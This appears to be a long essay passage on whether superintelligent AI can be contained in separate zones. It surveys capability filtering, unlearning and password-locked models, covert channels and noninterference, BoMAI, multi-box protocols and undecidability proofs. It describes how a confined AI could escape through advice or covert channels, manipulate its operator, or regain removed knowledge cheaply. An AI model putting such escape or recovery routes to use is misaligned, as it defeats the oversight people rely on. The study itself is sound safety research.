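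Luuk's figures also support limiting intelligence. In the digital scenario, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.1 slows an agent by a factor of 8.6, while authorization delays slow it by a factor of 4.9. In the physical scenario, the factors are 8.9 and 1.9. He repeats Bostrom's objection that somebody else will then build a full-strength system, but this objection is much weaker against a zone than against a box. A zone that limited chips and imposed authorization delays would get some protection from each.

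### Taking knowledge away

K multiplies I in the model, which is also a reason to keep a visitor ignorant. Developers can either remove knowledge from a finished AI model or prevent the AI model from learning it.

Removing an ability after a model has been trained works badly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that current "unlearning" methods, which train a finished model to lose an ability, fail after a few steps of further training by an adversary. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models built to show certain abilities only when given a password. A little further training often brought those abilities back without the password. A model can therefore stop showing an ability inside a zone and still have it.

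Preventing a model from learning an ability works better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main collection. The resulting models scored at chance on one test of the missing knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

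Later work found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering either individual tokens or whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses medical ability during the main training, also reports that this ability separates more sharply from others at larger scale.

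All this makes the knowledge harder to regain, but the cost can still be small. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about $50 of computing, assuming the attacker already had suitable data. They also trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. These models were worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but about as good with other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 in the most expensive case.

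Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, explain part of why the knowledge comes back with so little data. They trained chess models that never learned directly from positions in which a player was in check. In such positions with more than one legal reply, the model's top-ranked legal reply was the one actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. The model still often preferred moves that ignored the check, so it had not learned the rule, but it had learned most of what it needed to apply it well. Once allowed to learn directly from check positions, the models acquired the skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting a warm-up phase without that direct learning.

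The saving grew as the models improved on everything else. *Deep Ignorance* and its successors measured how much a filter takes away at a given moment. Marosi and Antal show that the loss is better described as a delay, and that less data is needed to end it as models improve in general. They found the same pattern when they withheld a programming language from a 7-billion-parameter model. But Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more data to recover, as a share of their training. They trained models of every size on the same amount of data, which may explain some of the difference.

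Chess is also a favorable case for recovery, because the legal replies to a check follow from how the pieces move, which a model can learn from all the other positions. Whether a new compound is toxic does not follow from the rest of a library in the same way, which is Luuk's point about Archimedes. A superintelligence that arrived without some body of knowledge could probably reconstruct the parts that follow from what it still knew, but would need experiments or documents for the rest.

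### Knowledge in the prompt

Documents are easy to obtain, and a model can use what it reads without further training. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argued that instructions in a prompt can supply knowledge that a model has lost or never had, even if the unlearning was perfect. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract containing the answer, their filtered models answered well, much as the unfiltered model did.

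One partial defense, called circuit-breaking, is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. Models with circuit-breaking failed to use the answer even when it was in the text supplied to them. But no model withstood an attacker who combined supplied text with further training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes more generally that search tools limit what any change to training can guarantee. A zone that strips a visitor of knowledge must therefore also keep out the texts that would restore it and any outside mind that could dictate them.

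The same weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous knowledge out of its model and put it in a database that the model may consult only when working for trusted users. If the database stays in the higher zone, a system that crosses the boundary loses access to that knowledge without any change to its parameters, provided that it kept no record of what it retrieved.

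Another approach stores the knowledge in a removable part of the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and let articles labeled as biology change only a small set of parameters. Setting those parameters to zero afterward removed much of the biology, so one training run produced versions of the model with and without that knowledge. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore it, compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning. The researchers expect that the version without the knowledge could still use biology supplied in a prompt.

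*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that comes closest to making an ability stop working on entry to a zone. The method adds small modules to a network and trains each on one kind of data. An operator can then switch off any module while the model is in use. A model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. These four modules allow 16 combinations, and the operator can choose a different one for each deployment. In scaling tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on its data.

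A border post could work the same way, with an official who switches off the virology module of every model that enters. But each model would lose only part of its ability in virology. In a test with children's stories, a model with one topic switched off still wrote about that topic as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training, because most of what makes a good story is common to all topics. The gap widened in larger models. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens to test whether a model could relearn what was switched off, and they expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the ability.

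A more serious limitation is that the official has to control the copy of the model that enters the zone. A company can switch off any part of a model it runs, but a superintelligence that built itself has no reason to keep its dangerous knowledge in a labeled module. It could also bring a second copy of that knowledge into the zone.

### Can ability be cut into domains?

A zone could admit only systems built for one job, so that it would not have to search general minds for dangerous knowledge. The engineer Eric Drexler gave this idea an influential form in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which described advanced AI as a collection of services. Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, summarizes a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. Drexler contrasted this with an agent that pursues open-ended goals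 indefinitely. Such a zone might admit a service that translates documents and another that predicts protein shapes, but refuse the agent.

The problem is that services can be combined. Mateusz points out that a model's abilities can grow when somebody builds it into a larger system, and that the whole system's abilities are what matter. An inspector who approves each service separately still does not know what somebody could build from a hundred of them inside the zone. Developers have also moved toward general models that browse the web, use tools and run code by themselves, so services with fixed limits are less typical than they seemed in 2019.

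Bounded AI, which Mateusz proposed in early 2025 while working at the research group Convergence Analysis, keeps the idea of limits but lets the system act by itself within its domain. The proposal describes systems as points in a space with one dimension for each ability. One threshold marks the combinations of abilities that could deliver much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence. Another, further out, marks the combinations that could cause a catastrophe nobody can interrupt. Mateusz proposes building only the systems between the two thresholds, which are useful and not catastrophic.

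A system in the band would be strong in some abilities and deliberately weak in others. Mateusz gives the example of a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs and tests them on cells. It needs to understand the scientific literature, design experiments and correct them when they go wrong. It must not be good at persuading people, or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. Someone outside the system checks each experiment before it runs, and the assistant's weaknesses are supposed to prevent it from getting around the check. If the makers are unsure that a system is weak enough, they must also be able to notice harmful effects early and stop them.

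The same essay gives a stranger example, a scientist AI that has learned everything in Sumerian. A simpler model translates its output into English, but only if the subject is medical research. If the scientist AI escaped, it would have trouble manipulating anyone, and unexplained Sumerian on the internet would reveal the escape. Mateusz does not necessarily take the scheme seriously, and a superintelligence could surely learn English. But the example shows how lacking one ability might limit the use of many others, at least for a weaker system.

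Mateusz acknowledges that it is unclear whether the band exists. The best evidence for it is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and can do little else. The essay also cites the uneven abilities of early-2025 models, such as one that answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe perfectly. These gaps were accidental, and the essay warns that they might not last. The band is also probably thinnest where people most want it, in fields such as medical research and software engineering, because the abilities that bring great benefits there are hard to separate from those that could do great damage.

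A commenter on the essay raised the main objection, which is that an AI that reasons very well in one narrow field but cannot reason about taking over the world would be ideal, but seems hard to build with present understanding. Human psychology gives some support to both sides. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, yet dyslexia and dyscalculia impair a single ability and leave general intelligence intact.

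Experiments on neural networks give the objection some support. Michaud and colleagues found, on an artificial task, that a network sometimes has to train on a wide range of data before it can learn a particular narrow skill. They also found that skills are often not confined to separate components, so removing unwanted skills can damage useful ones. Roland and colleagues also accept that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, separating them may be impossible.

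Nearly all the successes in filtering involve subjects with their own vocabulary, which a filter can look for, such as medicine, virology, viral proteins and a programming language. The abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous to a lower zone are more likely to be planning, persuasion and finding flaws in other people's systems. None of these experiments has removed an ability of that kind. A model can learn planning from a cookbook and persuasion from almost any novel, so a filter would have to remove most of the text that makes the model useful.

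## Can information be kept from crossing the boundary?

Removing a visitor's knowledge does little good if a mind outside the zone can send it back in, so a zone must also meet the condition of separation and receive no exports from above. Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since the early 1970s, mostly to protect secrets. They have defined a sealed boundary precisely and found that sealing one takes substantial resources. A superintelligence behind a perfect seal would also be useless to anyone below.

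### A prisoner who gives advice

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the confinement of superhuman machines "intrinsically impractical." He was replying to Drexler, who had argued that people could confine such machines physically or with built-in rules, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being prisoners in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

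At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes 32 seconds of the masters' time, and one day outside gives the prisoner more than 2,700 years. But the conclusion needs several premises besides speed:

1. The prisoner wants to get out.
2. The masters read its advice and act on some of it.
3. Some advice that they would accept would also lead to its release.
4. The prisoner can find that advice by thinking, with what little it knows of the world outside.
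5. The masters won't recognize the advice for what it is.

Speed alone doesn't guarantee that the prisoner finds the right advice, because it learns about its masters only as fast as they type. If they reply once a minute, it waits almost two years of its own time for each reply, like Luuk's agents waiting for experiments. Vinge himself doubted that speed was enough. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He expected stronger superintelligences to differ profoundly from people. This strengthens his argument, because their masters would have even less chance of seeing through the advice.

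A confined superintelligence can escape through the channel its operators opened to get its advice, so it doesn't need a hidden one. This argument fails if the operators never act on anything the system writes, but then they also lose their reason for keeping it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Twenty years earlier, Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, had considered how to confine a much simpler program in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, such as one that calculates taxes. The program needs the customer's private data, and the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to its owner, whatever its author has written into it.

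The simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the program from calling any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, because even reading a disk involves the supervisor, the program that runs the machine for all its users. His more workable rule lets the program call others if the customer trusts them or if they are confined in the same way. The program must also keep no information between jobs.

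Lampson divided leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program writes something that an outsider reads later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the job, have to carry some information. Covert channels are paths not meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is.

His remedy for the last two kinds is masking, in which the customer decides in advance everything the program puts into them. He compared it to a purchase order, where the buyer sets the terms and the seller can only accept or refuse. The supervisor then holds the program to those terms, slowing it down if necessary. In a zone, masking would mean that people below fix the length, form and arrival time of every answer before they ask the question.

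Since masking can take a lot of resources, Lampson also suggested accepting some leakage and capping the amount. But a channel has to be found before it can be capped, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Rules for higher and lower levels

By the early 1980s, a few US military computers held some data classified above the clearance of some of their users. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* calls this "multilevel" operation. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had devised two rules for such machines in the 1970s. A user may not read data above their own level or write data below it. The ban on writing downward stops a program with access to secrets from copying them into a public file.

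If zones replace clearances, people in the lower zone can't read anything from the upper zone, and minds in the upper zone can't write anything to the lower one. Information can still move upward. A superintelligence could read everything in the lower zone, and the residents could send it whatever they liked, but it could not reply.

These rules govern access, but they do not define what it means for no illegal information to flow, as Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* point out. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied a definition in 1982, which they called noninterference. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains that one security domain does not interfere with another if none of the first domain's actions can influence what the second later sees.

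To test a system, take any sequence of commands w from users at both levels. Let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from the higher level deleted. The higher level does not interfere with the lower one if, for every possible w,

what the lower level sees after w = what the lower level sees after purge(w)

Suppose a machine above the boundary and a person below it share a system for booking one meeting room. The machine books the room for noon. The person then asks for noon, and the system replies that the room is taken. If the machine had not booked the room, the system would have replied that it was free. The machine therefore interferes with the person, even though it wrote to no file below the boundary and the person read none above it. Giving each level its own room would fix this, but would require a second room.

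Regions of the physical world would have great trouble passing a test of strict noninterference, because passing would require that they share no market, power grid or sky. If a superintelligence buys copper in one region, copper gets more expensive next door, and if it builds machines around the Sun, the neighbors lose sunlight.

Covert channels are hard to close even inside a computer. A Purdue University lecture summarizes a 1975 paper in which Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. One proposal was to show each user a virtual clock that depends only on that user's own activity, but users can also judge time from outside the system. Debugging doesn't solve the problem either, because a covert channel is typically a side effect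 of trusted software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*.

### One bit per second

Even a covert channel that carries only one bit per second carries 86,400 bits in a day, which is 10,800 characters at eight bits each, or roughly 1,800 words. In a year it carries 3.9 megabytes, about as much text as six novels.

It is still far too slow to transmit a large model. A two-trillion-parameter model, which would fit on eight Rubin chips at one byte per parameter, would take about 500,000 years to cross. A cap at this level therefore prevents the superintelligence from entering, though its plans still can.

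Unlike an ordinary message, a covert signal works only if somebody below knows where to look for it and how to decode it. Covert channels are therefore most dangerous once an earlier export has put a receiver in place, much as the Skroderiders' carts let the Blight reach their owners in Vinge's novel.

### Why a good plan is hard to keep out

People who only want to run their own lives without a superintelligence taking over might be content with a sealed boundary. But people in lower zones who want new medicines or better power stations will want designs from higher zones. A drug designed in a higher zone can cure patients in a lower one, and a plan for winning an election can work there without its author being present. Towns that accept such help will tend to outdo those that refuse it, so pressure to open the boundary will come from lower zones as well as higher ones.

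Lampson noted that a program might not only leak data but also fail to perform as advertised. He saw no general technical solution to the second problem short of certifying the program, and he set it aside. His customer could at least use the wrong output as evidence for a complaint, but people who take advice from a superintelligence may have that evidence only after they have acted on the advice.

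The length of an answer limits what a superintelligence can do with it. An answer of n bits is one of 2ⁿ possible answers, so if nothing else about the answer affects how people react, the superintelligence can choose among at most 2ⁿ courses of events, however intelligent it is. Ten bits allow 1,024 choices, and 33 bits allow about 8.6 billion, enough to single out any person alive.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on risk. Suppose an answer picked at random would lead to some disaster with probability p. Since p is the average over all 2ⁿ possible answers, their individual probabilities add up to 2ⁿ × p, and no single answer's probability can exceed that total. A mind that wants the disaster can therefore raise its probability to at most 2ⁿ × p. The table applies this limit to a disaster that a random answer would cause one time in a billion.

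| Length of answer | Possible answers | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 1 in 500 million |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | no limit |

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so thirty bits is about five words.

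The ceiling also applies to benefits. If a random answer would solve a problem one time in a billion, even the best ten-bit answer has only about a one-in-a-million chance of solving it. If an answer is long enough to solve the problem reliably, its length no longer rules out the disaster.

Short answers can be dangerous too, because the number of bits in an answer doesn't measure the consequences of acting on it. A reply to "Is this reactor safe to start?" takes one bit, and a wrong one could cause an accident. Limiting the length of answers is reassuring only if the people asking know that nearly every possible answer is safe to act on. They could check all 1,024 ten-bit answers one by one, but there are about a trillion 40-bit answers. Ten yes-or-no questions a day also add up to 3,650 bits in a year. If an answer can arrive at any of a thousand distinguishable moments, its timing adds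 about ten bits.

The trade-off is milder when people can check an answer and only one answer is right. The prime factors of a 600-digit number, listed in order, take about 2,000 bits to write down, but anyone with a computer can check them. A superintelligence that wants its answer accepted can choose only whether and when to give it, so it controls one bit plus whatever the timing reveals. Few of the problems people want solved have a single, checkable answer. Many different vaccine designs might pass every test, for example, and the superintelligence would choose which one people get.

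In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treated a similar trade-off as an engineering problem. They sorted containment into three grades by how inconvenient it is. Light containment uses ordinary tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes. All the major products they looked at had been found to have critical flaws within the previous two years. Medium containment adds modest inconvenience, for example by keeping the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment, the only grade they considered suitable for a superintelligence, might allow it a few yes-or-no answers, in shuffled order, or put its data center in a very inaccessible place. They expected developers in a race to refuse heavy containment because they would fall behind.

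Babcock and colleagues' containment guidelines recommend withholding information that a system could use against its keepers, but this makes the system harder to align. It has to study people to learn what they value, and the same knowledge would help it manipulate them. A persuasive enough system might also talk its human gatekeepers into releasing it. Babcock and colleagues concluded that containment is a tool for testing AI systems while developers make them safe rather than a long-term solution, but a zone would have to last for as long as people live in it.

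### An agent with no use for the outside world

Another approach leaves the channel open and removes the agent's reason to abuse it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI learns by reinforcement, so it tries to earn as much reward as possible. If an ordinary agent of this kind becomes very capable, its surest way to high reward may be to take control of whatever supplies the reward, including the people.

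BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator replies with a text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can open the door at any time by pressing a button, but the episode then ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns zero. The agent chooses its texts only to maximize its reward in the current episode.

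So nothing the agent causes outside can help it. It might persuade the operator to go out and make it rich, but by then the rewards for that episode are fixed, and the agent places no value on rewards from later episodes. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the general argument that an agent with almost any goal will seek power.

The room needs to hold information in only until the episode ends. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe such a room in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, and think a nation or a large company could afford it. The design is meant to keep the information the operator can transmit during an episode below a chosen number of bits. The operator sits in a glass cell, surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum, two concrete boxes and a cage that blocks radio. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases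 the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus. They rate the danger to the operator as much lower than that of coal mining. They dismiss signals carried by neutrinos because a human body stops only about one neutrino every few years.

### What the proof assumes

The room makes outside power useless to the agent, but the agent still has to learn this. It starts with a vast collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the next reply and reward, and gives each a starting probability. As evidence comes in, it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and it plans each episode with whichever model is then most probable. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the texts instead. The chance of this is

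min(1, η × IG)

where IG is the amount the agent expects to learn by watching the mentor, and η is a constant. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only so much to learn, and the chance falls toward zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They suspect it would earn far more.

Some mistaken beliefs could persist no matter how much evidence the agent sees. One world-model might equate the reward with the number that the operator enters, and another with the number in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the door opens. As long as nobody changes the number in memory, both models predict the reward perfectly. But an agent that planned with the memory model would have a reason to get someone outside to tamper with the computer.

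The designers deal with this by penalizing memory. A model's starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it can use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model with ten extra cells starts out 1,024 times less probable. Memory is unlimited between episodes, so a model can use fewer cells during an episode by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and working out the changes later. This doesn't work for a model in which the episode's rewards depend on events that the agent has set in motion outside.

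A benign model is one whose rewards have no such dependence. The safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(after some episode, the agent always plans with a benign model) = 1

In other words, a severe enough penalty on memory makes it as likely as anyone wants that the agent eventually stops seeing any point in outside power. The result depends on these assumptions:

- *Prior support.* The agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true way of choosing. To be sure of this, the agent has to consider something like every computable world, so nobody could run it in practice.
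- *Space requirements.* Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.
- *An intact computer.* Nobody has tampered with the machine that runs the algorithm.
- *A sealed room.* Nothing that the agent causes outside can affect the current episode's rewards.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption about space, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. The 2021 paper examines ten control problems from OpenAI Gym, a public set of tests, and finds the narrowest neural network that did better than the median on each. These networks tended to be wider for larger problems, from 8 units for a pendulum described by three numbers to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. But an easier walking task, also described by 24 numbers, needed only 400 units, so difficulty matters as well as size. The assumption also concerns a room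 inside a larger world, and the researchers, who call their evidence preliminary, found no data on cases where one environment contains another.

The theorem also does not specify when the change occurs. For the period before the change, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

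### What the operator carries out

The operator still leaves with everything the agent wrote, which may be thousands of bits. The protection is that the agent has no reason to use those bits to bring about one outcome outside the room rather than another. When Cohen invited criticism online of an early draft of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), he conceded that nobody can rule out side effects outside the room, because they are "the only reason it's useful."

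Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that the agent gives answers that look good to a human but may not be good, and that people who relied on it would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave an example in which the box itself causes the error. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, the agent will say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the door and end the agent's rewards.

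Dai also worried that the agent might earn its reward by manipulating the operator, perhaps by instilling a worldview that calls for great generosity toward the agent. The operator might then spread harmful ideas outside, even though the agent never aimed for that. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely unless the agent was trying to cause it. Dai saw a greater than 90% chance that some such manipulation is the best way to earn reward if episodes and answers are long enough.

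Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators use a later episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier answer, so that they gradually become better judges. Dai pointed out that the counterarguments also need checking, and that the number of arguments to explore grows exponentially. The 2021 paper describes two variants that might help. In one, two agents debate in the same room, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent succeeds when its text improves the operator's predictions of real events. People score those predictions later against a record that the agent believes it cannot influence.

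BoMAI might make a good adviser for people in a lower zone, but it is safe only because its designers made it value nothing beyond the current episode. A superintelligence with lasting goals, placed in the same room, would have a strong reason to use the operator to influence the world outside. The design therefore offers no protection against information exported by other minds.

### Superintelligences that check one another

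*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes keeping several very different superintelligences in separate boxes, where they cannot communicate with people or directly with one another. Through a shared interface, each can submit a proof that it is aligned, judge the others' proofs, ask to modify itself, vote on such requests and report hidden messages. The systems can read one another's proofs, requests and reports, but not one another's verdicts. A system gains reputation for correct verdicts and loses it for wrong ones. It is released when it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have verified its proof.

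The protocol determines which verdicts are correct by looking for the largest group of systems that regularly agree. Negozio compares this to students who claim that a flat tire made them miss an exam. A professor who asks each of them separately which tire it was will get matching answers if they are honest, and probably not if they are lying. If two honest systems err at rates ε₁ and ε₂, they agree with probability

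1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + 2ε₁ε₂

which is 82% when each errs a tenth of the time. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees exactly half the time. With n systems, at least two of them honest, and m items to judge, the method then identifies the honest group with probability at least

1 − n(n − 1)e^(−2mγ²)

where γ is the allowed gap between measured and expected agreement. For ten systems, 300 items and a γ of 0.15, the chance of failure is at most about 1 in 8,000.

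The assumption about dishonest pairs is hard to believe. Each verdict is either yes or no, so two systems are more likely to agree by chance than in the example of the car's four tires. Systems that approved every proof in the hope of getting out would always agree, even without communicating. If they outnumbered the honest systems, the protocol would treat their verdicts as the truth. A system could also judge honestly until it received a proof that mattered to it.

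Negozio admits several other limits. The protocol needs a great deal of computing power, and it requires secure boxes and very different superintelligences, but he does not explain how to make either. If full alignment is impossible, the protocol runs forever and releases nothing. More boxes also mean more chances of an escape. If each of 20 boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18%. While the protocol works as intended, people outside receive no advice, and the first thing to come out is a superintelligence whose proof of alignment no human has checked.

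## Has containment been proved impossible?

The containment schemes described so far all have weaknesses, but better engineering might remove some of them. Engineering could not overcome a mathematical proof that containment is impossible. The Max Planck Society announced something close to such a proof in its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which credited computer scientists with showing that a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible to control."

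The argument first appeared in a 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version under the same title in 2021. Its central theorem is correct, but it rules out only a checker that can judge every possible program, and a boundary can work without such a checker.

### The halting problem

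Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts to ten stops. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem never will, though mathematicians needed more than 350 years to establish that. In 1936 Alan Turing asked whether one procedure could take any program and any input and always work out, in a finite time, whether the program would stop. He proved that no such procedure exists. In outline:

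1. Suppose somebody has written a procedure, Halt(P, I), that gives the right answer for every program P and input I.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of a program P and computes Halt(P, P), that is, whether P would stop if given its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, it stops.
3. Run Contrary on its own code. If Halt predicts that it will stop, it runs forever, and if Halt predicts that it will run forever, it stops.
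4. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no procedure answers every case correctly in finite time. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies Turing's trick to AI. Its example is a model that runs the safety test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that recognizes harmful cases. Alfonseca and colleagues don't define harm and assume only that the machine's programming language includes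 an operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans and finishes in finite time.

The proof turns a perfect harm-checker into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Take any computation T with any input I. It runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I, and then runs HarmHumans().
3. HaltHarm reaches its second step only if the first one finishes, so it harms people if and only if T halts on I.
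4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. "Harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since nothing can do that, no perfect harm-checker exists.

If T searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, HaltHarm is harmless, but a checker could establish that only by proving the theorem.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of the impossibility argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who proved a general version in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which anyone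 can count. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. They also conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent, so a zone can't have a perfect test for the programs it is meant to keep out.

### What the theorem leaves open

CSER's main objection is that people who care about safety need to judge particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, also acknowledges in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs."

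The busy beaver problem, an example from the original paper, has since illustrated the point. It asks how much a very simple computer can do before it stops. In 2021 nobody knew the answer for machines with five internal states, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of them. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and proved that the longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. The 2021 version of the containment paper had already acknowledged that undecidability doesn't prevent an answer for a given number of states. Undecidability means that the method must get more complex without limit as the number of states grows. A superintelligence would be far more complicated than a five-state machine, but engineers can at least try to build one that is easy to analyze.

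Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program, and that the world it takes as input may contain any program. If a machine runs whatever program it finds in its input, nobody can decide for every input whether it will do harm. CSER replied that being able to run any program doesn't mean actually running it. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose what to compute for reasons, and engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That suggestion is harder to put into practice now that AI agents routinely write and run new programs.

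The theorem also allows for a cautious checker, which admits a program only after proving it safe and refuses everything else. This option is easy to miss because the definition of containment requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action. In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues grant that the best case in practice is an arbitrarily small error rate above zero. For the residents of a zone, the kind of error matters more than the rate. If the checker's only errors are to refuse harmless visitors, the residents lose some trade and advice but stay safe.

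Some of those refusals will be for programs that people can tell are well-behaved. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers a checker that is never wrong but may answer "don't know." In simplified form, someone writes a program that runs the checker on its own code and continues forever only if the answer is "well-behaved." An accurate checker can't give that answer, because giving it would make it false. So the program always stops, and anyone who trusts the checker can work this out, but the checker has to answer "don't know."

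Finally, the proof depends on the infinite memory of Turing's idealized computer, which no real machine has. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable, but waiting to find out is impossible in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats undecidability and this practical limit as separate obstacles, and concludes that no verifier can be infallible, complete (able to settle every case) and fast enough to use all at once. The cautious checker is infallible and fast enough to use, but not complete.

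### Verifying the boundary instead of the visitor

If a boundary holds against every program, no one has to predict what any of them will do. The software that separates two parts of a computer is a particular program, and its designers can keep it simple enough for formal verification. In formal verification, people or machines write a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

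The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the core of an operating system that controls what memory and devices other programs may use. It has 8,700 lines of C code and, by the count of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, 200,000 lines of proof. According to the seL4 project, the proofs show that the kernel does only what its specification describes, and that programs cannot read or change data without permission. OpenSecura's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* adds a form of noninterference between programs. If the proofs' assumptions hold, these guarantees apply whatever software runs on top, including a program like HaltHarm that no checker could judge.

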